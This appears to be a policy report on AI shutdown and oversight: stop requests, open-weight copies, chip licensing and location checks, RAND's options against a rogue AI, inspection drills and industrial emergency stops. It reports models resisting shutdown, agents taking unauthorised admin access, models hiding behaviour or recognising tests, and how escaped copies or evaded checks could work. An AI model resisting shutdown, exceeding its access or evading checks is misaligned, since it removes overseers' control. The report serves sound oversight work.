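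The experiments tested only switches that depend on the model's cooperation. Biyani and colleagues recorded replies to a message and note that a reply agreeing to stop doesn't prove that any process has ended. Palisade and the Berkeley team placed the shutdown mechanism where the model could tamper with it. None of them tested whether a model could stop its developer from switching off the servers. Grok 4's rate of up to 97% is therefore not evidence that xAI couldn't have shut Grok 4 down.

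Most of the abilities listed in the AI Kill Switch Act, such as stopping inference and cutting off access, do not depend on the model's cooperation. A developer should not count a model's trained obedience as one of them. If 0.3% of 50,000 agents ignored a stop message, 150 would keep running.

Cooperation is still useful in routine cases. An agent that accepts a stop request can save its work, list the programs it has started and leave things in a safe state, none of which happens when someone stops it abruptly. A sensible procedure would be to send a signed request, wait perhaps 30 seconds, then revoke the agent's credentials and stop its loop from outside, whatever the agent replies. If people suspect that the agent is acting against them, they should skip the request, which would only warn it.

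A shutdown switch is independent of an agent only while the agent can't reach it. The agents that gained administrator control of OpenAI's software store weren't supposed to have that access. Engineers therefore need to keep the shutdown controls on separate accounts and machines that no agent can log in to, not even those that help run the data centre.

Even then, a person has to decide to use the switch. An agent that hid its behaviour, or persuaded its operator that all was well, would never receive a stop request, and Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that it would get a perfect score on their test. Carey and Everitt point out that a system could also make itself so indispensable that switching it off would do more harm than leaving it on, so a sensible operator would leave it running. To prevent this, they would require that people can always shut the system down without making themselves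 worse off. A company can also become this dependent without any scheming by the AI, if it lets its fallback lapse.

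## Copies beyond the developer's reach and switches in chips

A developer can stop a model only on servers that the developer runs or whose owners follow its instructions. To stop other copies, lawmakers have to act before those copies exist, or work through the companies, chips and power supplies that the copies depend on.

### Why nobody can recall a copy

A model's weights are stored in an ordinary file. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second can transfer in about 13 minutes. People who have downloaded the file can pass it on, rename it or keep it on an offline disk. The developer can delete its own download page, but this doesn't remove the copies other people have. The software that runs the model doesn't need to contact the developer, so the developer can't stop the model by cutting a connection.

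A stolen copy is just as hard to recall, and the developer may not know it exists. The best protection is to make theft slow. If a company limits outgoing traffic from the machines that hold its weights to 10 megabits per second, a thief needs more than nine days to copy the same terabyte, which gives the company time to notice.

After transferring its weights, a model that copied itself out would still have to find machines that can run it, and pay for them or keep their owners from noticing. A terabyte of weights needs at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, so a copy that size could not run on a laptop. A cloud company could stop a copy on rented servers once somebody had identified the account, but if the model had spread to hacked machines in several countries, responders would have to find every one.

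The need for a data centre is only a temporary limit. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports in *Open-weight models* that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match the performance of frontier models within a year.

### How far open models are behind

The best open-weight models are roughly four to seven months behind the best closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that open models had lagged by an average of four months since January on its index of general capability. The average gap in score was 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October, it found a lag of six to seven months in hacking skills, where the strongest open model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The UK AI Security Institute estimated the lag in those skills at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the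 frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can't easily train a model for questions they haven't seen, so the private tests probably measure the lag more accurately.

If officials had kept Claude Fable 5 offline after June 2026 because of its hacking skills, people would still be able to download a model with similar skills around the turn of the year, assuming the lag of six to seven months holds. A duty that binds only companies hosting large commercial models would still cover the strongest models, where new dangers are likely to appear first, but it would only delay the spread of a dangerous capability by months.

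Those months are valuable if companies use them to repair their software. The repairs can also help attackers, because the code of a security fix may be public before users receive the update. In a test Epoch AI published in October, GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. An emergency order could not stop the copies of GLM-5.3 that people have already downloaded.

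### The case for open release

Users can adapt an open model to their needs and collaborate on it more easily, as Semafor notes, although they can also remove its safeguards. They can keep confidential data on their own machines. A hospital that runs an open model on its own servers has a fallback that no foreign government can take away, and its staff can shut down that copy themselves. Researchers also need access to a model's weights to study how to remove a capability and whether it comes back after retraining.

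The June 2026 order strengthened this case outside the United States. The next day, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone download and run it, and advertised borderless access. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes this and two other releases that week as responses to the order. Training such a model takes longer than a day, so the order can have affected little more than the timing and the advertising.

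Their usage figures are better evidence of demand, though the growth began well before the order. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models grew from less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. OpenRouter attracts customers who shop around, so the share among all AI users is probably much lower. Still, each government shutdown of hosted models gives foreign customers more reason to choose models that nobody can switch off.

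### What a law could do about published weights

A law could exempt published copies, as SB 1047 did by limiting the shutdown duty to derivatives the developer controlled. This avoids requiring developers to shut down copies they can't control, but it leaves those copies running.

Legislators could instead require safeguards before release, when the developer still has the only copy. Testers would try to retrain the model and check whether a dangerous capability came back. For knowledge of biological threats, leaving the relevant data out of the original training has withstood such retraining best, but nobody has shown an equally durable method for hacking skills. A test strict enough to be useful would therefore prevent developers from publishing models that are very good at programming.

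Duties on hosts are more practical. Many people who use open models pay a company to run them instead of downloading them. That company can close accounts, block requests and stop its copies as quickly as the original developer could. The AI Kill Switch Act seems to cover a host that earns $500 million a year from a sufficiently expensive open model, but it would miss twenty hosts that earn $30 million each. A lower revenue threshold for hosts would let officials stop most commercial use of a dangerous open model within one country. Attackers with their own chips or an account at a foreign host could still keep using it.

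Restricting publication of a model's weights would prevent copies from spreading. A milder rule would let the developer offer the model only as a hosted service for six months, then publish the weights if no serious danger appears. But the strongest open model for hacking is Chinese, so an American restriction would not affect it and would leave users with fewer American alternatives. A restriction would make most sense for a model far ahead of every open one, or as part of an international agreement.

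### Chips that need a licence

Anyone who runs a large model needs powerful chips, whether or not they obtained the weights legally. Several proposals would therefore put the switch in the chip.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) describes a chip that works only while it has a valid licence:

1. A regulator creates a small file that names one chip, gives the licence a number and sets an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace the chip's calculations.
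2. The regulator signs the file with a secret key, and the chip uses a matching public key to check the signature.
3. The chip checks that the licence number is higher than that of any licence it has used before, so its owner can't use an old one twice.
4. It records the number in secure memory and works until it has used up the allowance, then looks for another licence and halts if it finds none.

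A chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second uses about 900 trillion cycles in a week, so a regulator who wanted weekly renewals would set the allowance at that number. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests counting operations or memory transfers rather than cycles, and slowing a chip as an alternative to stopping it.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls licensing a "pause button" for AI development, but it would take effect slowly. In the 2024 design, a chip keeps running until its allowance runs out, even if the regulator has already decided to stop it. If chips had weekly licences that ended at different times, they would stop an average of three and a half days after that decision, and the last would stop after a week. Chips could also store spare licences to avoid interruptions, and each spare would add another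 week.

Shorter licences would stop chips sooner but make them more vulnerable to network failures. With hourly licences, a two-hour failure could halt every licensed data centre. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) recommends licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-delivered storage devices as a backup. Licensing is therefore better suited to disabling smuggled chips or enforcing a long pause in training than to stopping an agent in the middle of an attack. An expired licence also stops everything running on the chip, including harmless models such as one used by a hospital.

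The 2024 proposal aims for a system that could be ready within a year, ideally through an update to the firmware (the built-in control software) of chips already sold. AI chips can already count clock cycles, so part of the mechanism exists. But the owner has to install the update, and a smuggler has a strong reason not to. Under the plan in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, manufacturers would instead build licensing into future chips, which would probably require a law or treaty.

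Whoever holds the signing keys controls every licensed chip. A thief who copied the keys could issue unlimited licences, and an attacker who destroyed them all could permanently disable the chips. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes backing up the keys in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several independent parties to sign each licence. If a licence needed signatures from three of five governments, any three could keep the chips running or stop them by refusing to sign. This would reduce the risk of abuse by a single government, but data centres would still depend on foreign consent.

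### Chips that report their location

Location checks are closer to everyday use. The Decoder reports that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, offers software called Fleet Intelligence that checks a chip's location without GPS, by measuring how long the chip takes to exchange messages with the company's servers.

The check relies on the speed of light, which is about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If a reply arrives after 4 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 800 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 400 kilometres of the server. A chip moved from Singapore to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, could not answer a server in Singapore in less than 26 milliseconds. Its owner could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away but could not make the signal faster.

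Equipment along the route also adds delay, which makes the estimate less precise. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research centre, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is accurate enough to distinguish Singapore from Shenzhen, but not two neighbouring data centres.

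On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the tool already monitors more than 100,000 chips. Nvidia has given no start date, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has disclosed no penalties for refusing. The tool is software, so companies can use it without replacing their chips.

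An owner could defeat the location check by disconnecting the chip, or perhaps by extracting its secret keys and using them on another machine to answer the check. Nvidia also plans physical inspections, which would help with both problems. A location report doesn't show what a chip is running, and a chip in a permitted country can still serve remote customers in any other. The report can't stop a chip from running either, but responders could use it to work out which building to call.

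### Chips that enforce rules

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing each AI chip, or several together, in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip called a guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could also enforce rules about what the AI chip does.

Such rules could be much more precise than a licence. For example, the processor could load a model only if its owner had signed a permit for that chip. A thief would then need other chips to run a stolen copy. A list of banned models would interfere less with ordinary users but would be easy to evade, since a small change to the weights produces a file that no longer matches the list. A permit system is harder to evade, but whoever writes its rules could decide which models anyone may run.

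Most of the hardware still has to be built. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the processor must be fast enough for the checks, resist an attacker who gets through the enclosure, and have a reliable clock. People who distrust the manufacturer must also be able to audit it. Smaller security modules that protect secret keys already exist, and the US standard for certifying them, FIPS 140-3, could serve as a starting point.

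A software update can't add a sealed enclosure, so this design depends on replacing hardware. If manufacturers needed three years to develop the enclosure and owners used their chips for five, unsealed chips would remain in normal use for up to eight years after a law passed. Their share of computing power could fall faster. If the world's total doubled every year, the old chips would provide half of it one year after the changeover and an eighth after three years. But an eighth of the world's AI computing power would still be far more than a criminal or an escaped model needs.

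### The dispute over kill switches in chips

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The bill would require exported AI chips to have location verification. As introduced, it also allowed for later measures such as remote kill switches, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*.

That summer, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip the company had designed for China to comply with US export rules. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reports that the regulator demanded documents about an alleged backdoor that could shut the chip down remotely. Nvidia denied that the chip had one.

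NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in August 2025, declares that the company's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". It argues that a built-in switch would be a permanent flaw that hackers could exploit, in chips that also run medical scanners and air-traffic radar. Its main precedent is the Clipper Chip of 1993, an encryption chip with built-in access for the US government. Researchers found fundamental flaws in the chip, and the backdoor undermined users' trust.

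The argument is strongest against a secret switch with a single key. A public design that several parties have to operate together would avoid the secrecy, and a law could limit it to large data centres, which would exempt most scanners. Such a switch would still be a target for attackers, and its failure could disable a great many machines at once. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in the dispute, since foreign customers may avoid chips that the US government can switch off.

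China's accusation shows that the mere suspicion of a switch can cause trouble for a manufacturer, although Beijing also had other motives for discouraging purchases. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Beijing later steered its laboratories away from Nvidia's better H200 chip to create demand for Chinese chips.

Congress has since moved towards tracking rather than remote shutdown. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a revised text from that July, lists on-site audits, certification by American companies and location checks by timed messages as acceptable methods. A House committee approved the bill 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*.

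Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval congressional leaders needed to attach the bill to the annual defence package. Both chambers still have to pass the package, but they have done so every year for the last half century. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. As Eastland describes it, the bill contains no kill switch and would not help anyone stop a model running on chips inside the United States.

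### Cutting power and network connections

If people know which building a dangerous copy is running in, they can stop it without a special chip by cutting the power, including the backup supply. This also stops everything else in the building and erases the machines' working memory, which investigators may need.

Cutting the network connection isolates the machines but leaves them running. An agent inside can no longer reach its tools or send out its weights, and investigators can copy the memory before anyone turns off the power. In most emergencies it is better to cut the network before the power, unless the system controls equipment inside the building. Engineers have to find every connection, since a large data centre usually has several fibre routes.

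### Stopping an AI system that has spread worldwide

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, examines what the United States could do if an AI system had spread around the world, or was about to, and threatened the survival of the government or large numbers of people. It covers measures that one country might carry out alone, at short notice and with global reach.

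| Measure | What it would take | Why it might fail | Collateral damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions at high altitude, whose electromagnetic pulse damages electronics | About 150 explosions to cover a tenth of the Earth's land | Buildings shield computers | Loss of power and communications; possible nuclear retaliation |
| Withdrawing the routes that direct internet traffic | Control of nearly all the largest network companies, most of them probably outside the United States | The AI sets up other routes | Disruption of finance, public safety and industry |
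| Shutting down the root servers of the internet's address directory | Control of 12 operators, nine of them based in the United States | The AI uses numerical addresses, which don't need the directory | Similar, once stored copies of the directory expire after about a day |
| Disconnecting internet exchanges and undersea cables | Thousands of people at hundreds of sites | Private links and satellites still work | Similar; some regions could lose all contact |
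| "Digital vermin", programs that spread and use up the AI's computing resources | Advanced hacking skills and the ability to adapt | The AI removes them | They may be hard to remove afterwards |
| A "hunter/killer" AI that deletes the rogue one | Advanced hacking skills and a lot of computing power | Limits that keep it under control may make it too weak | It could escape control as well |

The electromagnetic pulse would cause the worst damage of the options, and its results are very uncertain. At full strength it could induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre piece of metal, enough to destroy small components. A windowless building with metal siding would weaken the field about tenfold, so the same piece inside would pick up about 50 volts. Nobody can know the effect on real data centres without setting off a pulse. It would also look like a first strike to other nuclear powers. Vermeer concludes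 that if the targets are known, cutting power to a group of data centres or a region would probably be better.

Partial internet shutdowns are more feasible than complete ones. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. But a shutdown would only contain the rogue AI, and people would then have to coordinate its removal without the internet. Vermeer considers AI tools more likely to work, though still highly speculative. Defenders could give a hunter/killer AI whole data centres, while the rogue system might have to gather computing power from hacked devices.

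Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to provide a reliable solution, so governments should concentrate on prevention and on planning with other countries in advance. This conclusion applies to an extreme case, an AI that can survive without human maintainers and may already have copies everywhere. It has little bearing on an escaped model running on a few rented servers, which a cloud company could stop within minutes of learning about it.

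Someone would first have to work out whose system it was and where it was running. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants acted as senior US security officials during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Establishing who was behind the attack emerged as a key need. Hugging Face had the same problem in July 2026, even though the agents' developer was in the same country and willing to help.

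## How an inspector could verify that a switch works

Responders who know whose AI system is causing harm still need its developer to be able to stop it. The AI Kill Switch Act would require covered companies to "maintain a technical capability" to stop their systems, but that requirement is too general for an inspector to test. An inspector needs claims that a test could prove false, such as "every copy of this model stops within ten minutes of the command".

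### Six claims to check

| Claim | Main evidence | What would disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| The company knows of every running copy | An inventory, compared with cloud bills, chip purchases and records of who copied the weights | A copy missing from the inventory |
| The stop reaches all of them | A drill, with server records, power readings and hardware attestation | A server that still answers requests |
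| It finishes within a stated time | Time-stamped records from an unannounced drill | One copy still running after the limit |
| The system can't block it | Lists of permissions; testers who log in with an agent's credentials | An agent's account that can change the shutdown controls |
| The fallback takes over | A drill that moves real work to the backup | Work that stops, or that staff no longer know how to do |
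| Only authorised people can use it | Forged and expired commands; interviews | A forged command that works, or a night with nobody on duty who may give a real one |

The time limit should depend on how fast the system acts. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) proposes that detection and intervention take less time than the system needs for any action relevant to safety. No human could meet that standard for an agent that acts every few seconds. A more practical approach is to estimate how much damage the system could do within the limit. If an agent makes five payments a minute, a ten-minute limit allows 50 more payments, and the company can decide whether it needs an automatic stop instead.

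The same paper calls for alternatives, such as isolating the network or revoking credentials, in case the normal shutdown fails. An inspector should therefore test these alternatives with the main switch disabled.

In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) identifies six places where someone can halt an agent. The developer typically controls only two of them, the model and the servers that run it, so an inspector who checks only the developer would miss much of the system. Perez argues for an interruption plan, agreed before deployment, that binds every party needed to stop the agent. An inspector could test part of such a plan by calling the cloud company's emergency contact outside business hours.

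Signed commands keep unauthorized people from using the switch, but strict access rules can also prevent a legitimate stop. If two people have to approve a shutdown, the inspector should find out what happens when one of them can't be reached.

### What records, meters and interviews can show

A company's inventory lists only the copies the company knows about, so an inspector should also search independently. In July 2026, OpenAI's responders overlooked a checkpoint for days. Suppose the inventory lists 200 running copies, and the inspector's own search of network traffic and cloud bills finds 50, of which 48 are on the list. The list seems to cover 96% of copies, so the true number is probably about 200 ÷ 0.96, or 208. This estimate assumes the inventory and the search don't tend to miss the same copies, but both could miss a copy that somebody hid on purpose.

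Stolen copies are even harder to check. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) warns that finding the hardware running a rogue system could be effectively impossible, although shutting the system down is fairly simple if it stays in known data centres. An inspector can test a company's control over its own copies but can't establish that no others exist.

Server records show when each copy stopped. They are weaker evidence if the company or an agent can edit them, so the servers should immediately send them to a machine that neither controls. Perez notes that cutting the power may also corrupt the logs. A drill should therefore check that the evidence survives, especially since the AI Kill Switch Act would require a company under an order to preserve its telemetry.

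An inspector can use power readings to check a stop without relying on the company's software. Suppose each chip in a hall of 1,000 uses 1 kilowatt when working and 0.3 when idle. If the hall still draws 335 kilowatts after a stop, instead of 300, the extra 35 kilowatts correspond to 50 working chips. The reading doesn't identify what they are running, and in a large hall it can miss many working chips. A hall of 100,000 idle chips draws 30 megawatts, so a meter with an error of 0.5% could miss 150 kilowatts, enough to run 16 copies of a model that needs 13 chips per copy.

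#### Attestation

Cryptographic attestation lets an inspector check what software a chip is running without trusting the company's account of it. Some data-centre chips already support it. A typical check has four steps:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip and publishes a matching public key.
2. When the machine starts, the hardware calculates a fingerprint of the software it loads. Changing the software changes the fingerprint.
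3. The inspector sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with the fingerprint. The random number prevents the company from replaying an old answer.
4. The inspector checks the signature with the public key and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved software.

The approved software might load only listed models and obey signed stop commands. The software's fingerprint would not identify a model loaded later unless the software also fingerprinted the model's weights. After a drill, each chip could attest that it had restarted with software that contains no model.

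Attestation covers only the chips the inspector knows about, so it has to be combined with purchase records and power readings. It also confirms only which software is running, not whether that software has flaws. If the approved program does not act on a stop command under heavy traffic, the switch will fail even though every chip passes attestation.

#### Interviews

Interviews can show whether anyone would use the switch. An inspector could ask the night engineer to find the shutdown instructions and explain when she may act alone, then ask her manager to do the same. If the written procedure lets her stop an agent but she believes she needs a lawyer's approval, the company will lose time in an emergency even if its software is good.

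Perez analysed 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm. In 972 of them, nobody stopped the system, and in 340 of those 972 (35%), someone had a means of stopping it but didn't use it. The share is approximate because two language models did most of the classification and because it is hard to tell an unused stop from a missing one.

### What a run of clean drills proves

A drill is the most direct evidence that a switch works, but one success proves little. If a switch fails with probability p each time, and drills are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is plausible, at 95% confidence, after no failures in n drills. For more than a few dozen drills, this rate is close to 3/n.

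| Clean drills | 3/n | Exact limit on the failure rate | Time needed at one drill a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 25% | 22% | 12 weeks |
| 60 | 5% | 4.9% | 14 months |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% | Almost 6 years |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 58 years |

Sixty drills without a failure therefore rule out only failure rates above about 5%. A company that drills once a month would need five years to run that many. After one year of monthly drills, a switch that fails one time in twenty would still have a 54% chance of a perfect record. If one of the 60 drills fails, the results rule out only failure rates above about 8%.

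Drills often provide fewer independent tests than they appear to. If a company stops 300 servers with one command, it has tested that command once, and a flaw in the command could affect all 300. Old results also become less relevant after software updates, because an update may have changed the switch.

Inspectors can learn more from each drill by recording how long it took. Four drills that last 4, 5, 7 and 9 minutes all meet a ten-minute limit, but the trend suggests that the next one may exceed it. The company can then look for the cause before the switch fails.

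Practising a full shutdown on customers would disrupt their work. *Beyond Training* (2026) defines an off-switch as documented procedures for limiting access, suspending a customer, retiring a model version and terminating the whole platform. A company could practise limits and suspensions every day on test accounts. It could also use an old model's retirement to practise a full shutdown, since most customers would already have moved to another version. Few companies would ever practise terminating the whole platform, which is the most drastic measure, so they would have the weakest evidence that it works.

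### Why the emergency may go differently

A drill that begins with the instruction to stop measures only how staff carry it out. It leaves out detecting the problem and deciding to act, which can take up most of the time to stop. An unannounced drill that begins with a realistic alert would let the inspector see how long staff take to notice it, who decides whether to stop the system, and whether anyone hesitates to interrupt paying customers. But too many such drills could lead staff to assume that a real alarm is another exercise.

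Companies also tend to practise under good conditions, such as a quiet hour with experts present and a healthy network. In an emergency, whatever is causing the harm may also have damaged the switch. The agents that took administrator control of OpenAI's software store could have interfered with any shutdown tool that relied on the store, and a drill with well-behaved agents would not have exposed that weakness.

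The 3/n limit applies only to conditions like those in the drills. Sixty successes on quiet Sundays don't establish a 5% limit for a weekday with hostile agents and a broken network connection. An inspector should vary the conditions, for example by blocking the main control route, stopping agents in the middle of a task, or telling the most experienced engineer not to help. Sixty successful drills split evenly across six very different situations give only ten for each, so a failure rate as high as 26% is still plausible in any one of them. A company can't realistically run enough drills to be certain that a switch works, so it also needs a switch simple enough for engineers to examine directly.

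### What the laws would make auditors check

#### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act provides for an audit only after a company has confirmed that it complied with an emergency order. In the U.S. House of Representatives text, the audit covers only compliance with that order, and may also use telemetry or other forensic review. If the order was to suspend 40 accounts, the audit would not have to establish whether the company could have shut down the model.

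The bill does not explicitly require companies to hold drills before an incident. The Secretary could perhaps require them in the rules on shutdown capability, since a company can hardly show that it maintains a capability it has never tried. A company might object that Congress authorised rules about having the capability, not about proving it. Before an incident, the Secretary could also subpoena inventories and the results of any drills. CISA's planned standards could recommend drills, but companies would be free to ignore the recommendation.

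A company that found a fault in its switch during a drill might not have to tell anyone, because the bill's duty to report incidents excludes "structured testing," which probably includes drills. The department might then learn of the fault only when it orders the company to use the switch. Congress could fix this by requiring companies to run regular drills and report the results. Rules for electronic trading already require annual tests.

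#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act emphasizes design more. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must assess the system's human-oversight measures in the technical documentation. National authorities can restrict or recall a system if that documentation is missing. For most of the listed high-risk uses, the provider checks its own compliance. Perez points out that none of the Act's duties to suspend, correct or report requires anyone to confirm that a system has stopped running.

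Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), interprets the stop-button clause as calling for a way to deactivate the system, an associated procedure, or both. In its nonbinding guide, AESIA advises organisations that use a system to run acceptance tests. It also suggests a "forced error" mode, which produces deliberate mistakes to test whether staff rely too heavily on the system. This would test for a weakness that an ordinary drill misses, because people who trust a faulty output have no reason to use the switch.

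More specific tests depend on technical standards, which were still under development when *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) appeared. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, such standards turn the Act's requirements into technical specifications and help providers demonstrate compliance. A draft on human oversight, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), was open for public comment until 7 October. It has sections on reaction time, cases where real-time human intervention isn't technically possible, and the transition to a safe state. If the final version keeps these sections, an auditor could ask a provider how long its overseers have to react and whether the system can be stopped within that time.

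#### Illinois

Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the comparable laws in California and New York require none. New York's legislature had passed an audit requirement, but it was dropped in later negotiations, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

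An Illinois auditor will report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by the first chamber, lists ten topics for those frameworks. They include responding to critical safety incidents and managing models that get around oversight, but not the ability to shut a model down.

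The NYU centre explains that the audits will measure companies largely against their own promises. Perez found that the existing safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI contain commitments to delay or withhold models, but none to build a way to stop a model already in use. An auditor may therefore have no shutdown commitment to check.

The developer must give its auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. That clearly covers documents such as inventories and drill records, but it is less clear whether an auditor could insist on watching a live shutdown. Independent reviewers with access can find gaps, as METR and Redwood Research did in their review of OpenAI's internal monitoring, which they reported on in October 2026 (The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*).

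### Testing whether a capability is really off

A disabled capability needs different tests, because the model keeps running. Suppose a company says it has disabled its model's ability to write attack code. Testers could begin by giving the same tasks to the original model, the restricted one and a model that never had the skill. If these models score 80%, 18% and 15% respectively, most of the ability appears to be gone.

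The testers then have to try to restore the disabled skill. They would ask in other languages, divide a task into harmless-looking pieces, put reference material in the prompt, and try every route to the model, including its agent mode. If attackers might be able to retrain the model, the testers should also fine-tune copies of it and of the model that never had the skill on increasing amounts of relevant text. If the restricted model recovers the skill much faster than the other model learns it, the company probably hid the skill instead of removing it, as happened with several methods that researchers undid with brief retraining.

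One successful attempt proves that people can still reach the capability. Failed attempts are only weak evidence that they can't, because the result depends on the testers' skill, time and budget. The 3/n rule doesn't help, since the testers' attempts are not a random sample of what future attackers will try. Testers could try a thousand prompts of one kind and still miss the one that works.

Testers' failure to recover a disabled skill is more informative if they first attack a model in which the skill is known to be only hidden. If they can't recover it there, their failure on the model being inspected is very weak evidence that the skill is gone. Their report should also state how much effort they made, for example that four people tried for two weeks without recovering the skill and that $20,000 of retraining didn't restore it. A company should repeat the tests after each major update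 and when researchers publish a new method of attack.

The right test also depends on where the control is located. *Beyond Training* rates the kind of off-switch it describes as usable now against ordinary users and with cooperative business customers. It rates controls that rely on the model itself as only partly effective against someone who fine-tunes a model of medium capability, and inadequate when the model is highly capable. Controls on the developer's servers may work better against fine-tuning, because retraining the model doesn't change them. An inspector should still test the model on its own as well as the product, in case somebody steals the weights.

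### When a model recognises the test

A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test can make a control look better than it is. In OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), training reduced the o3 model's rate of covert actions, such as withholding information relevant to a task, from 13% to 0.4%. But OpenAI warned that models' growing ability to recognise evaluations may have affected such results.

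Suppose a model recognises 900 of 1,000 shutdown trials as tests and stops in all of them. In the other 100, it ignores the request ten times. The measured failure rate is 1%, but the rate in real use could be 10%. If the model recognised all 1,000 as tests and stopped each time, the 3/n rule would seem to rule out failure rates above 0.3%, but the trials would provide no evidence of how it acts when it believes a request is real.

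This problem matters much less for a switch outside the model, such as one that cuts off the servers. It is serious for stop messages and disabled capabilities, because a model could deliberately do badly on a test of a skill. Fine-tuning the model on correct answers can sometimes bring out an ability it was withholding.

Inspectors can also make tests harder to recognise by applying the method of Biyani and colleagues to recordings of the company's own agents. If failures are more common in the trials that look most like real work, inspectors should base their estimate on those trials rather than on the average.

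## What mandatory stop controls have done in other industries

Regulators have required emergency stops on factory machines for decades and have more recently placed similar requirements on automated traders and driverless-car companies. Some of these companies have still had serious failures, mostly because nobody stopped the system in time or because stopping it created a new danger.

### Emergency stops on machines

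The EU's Machinery Regulation, which replaces an older directive in January 2027, requires most machines to have at least one emergency stop. A manufacturer may leave it out if it would not reduce the risk, for example because it would not stop the machine any faster. The stop has to work in every operating mode, and releasing the button must not restart the machine.

The international standard IEC 60204-1, on the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three categories of stop.

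| Category | What the control does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts power to the moving parts at once | Heavy parts keep turning, and a raised load may fall |
| 1 | Brings the machine to a halt, then cuts the power | The motor and its controls have to work during the stop |
| 2 | Brings the machine to a halt and leaves the power on | A fault could start the machine moving again |

Another standard, ISO 13850, allows only categories 0 and 1 for emergency stops. Category 2 suits ordinary pauses, such as when a motor must hold a part in place between steps.

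Cutting a machine's power immediately may leave it dangerous for longer than braking it first. Suppose a saw blade turns 50 times a second. Without power, it might coast for 30 seconds and make 750 more turns. If the motor brakes it to a standstill in 3 seconds and then loses power, it makes only 75. A slower stop is sometimes safer. A crane carrying molten metal might be able to halt in half a second, but the metal would spill, so its designer has it slow down over several seconds.

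For an AI agent, cutting off inference resembles category 0. Sending a signed stop request before revoking the agent's credentials resembles category 1. Pausing the agent but leaving its credentials active resembles category 2 and has the same weakness, because a fault or an attacker could restart the agent. The safe state in Article 14 of the EU AI Act follows the same reasoning as a controlled stop.

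It is hard to measure how many injuries emergency stops have prevented, because nearly all comparable machines have them and factories also installed guards and trained workers. The engineering case for them is strong but limited. If a conveyor belt moves at 2 metres a second and a worker needs one second to hit the button, the belt travels 2 metres before it begins to slow down. The EU rules therefore require manufacturers to treat the emergency stop as a backup to guards and other protection, not as a substitute.

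The comparison with AI is closest for a robot and weakest for an agent that works online. A worker beside a machine can usually see the danger, and the danger ends once the parts stop moving. An agent may do its damage on a distant server, where nobody is watching and a script can keep running after the agent stops.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

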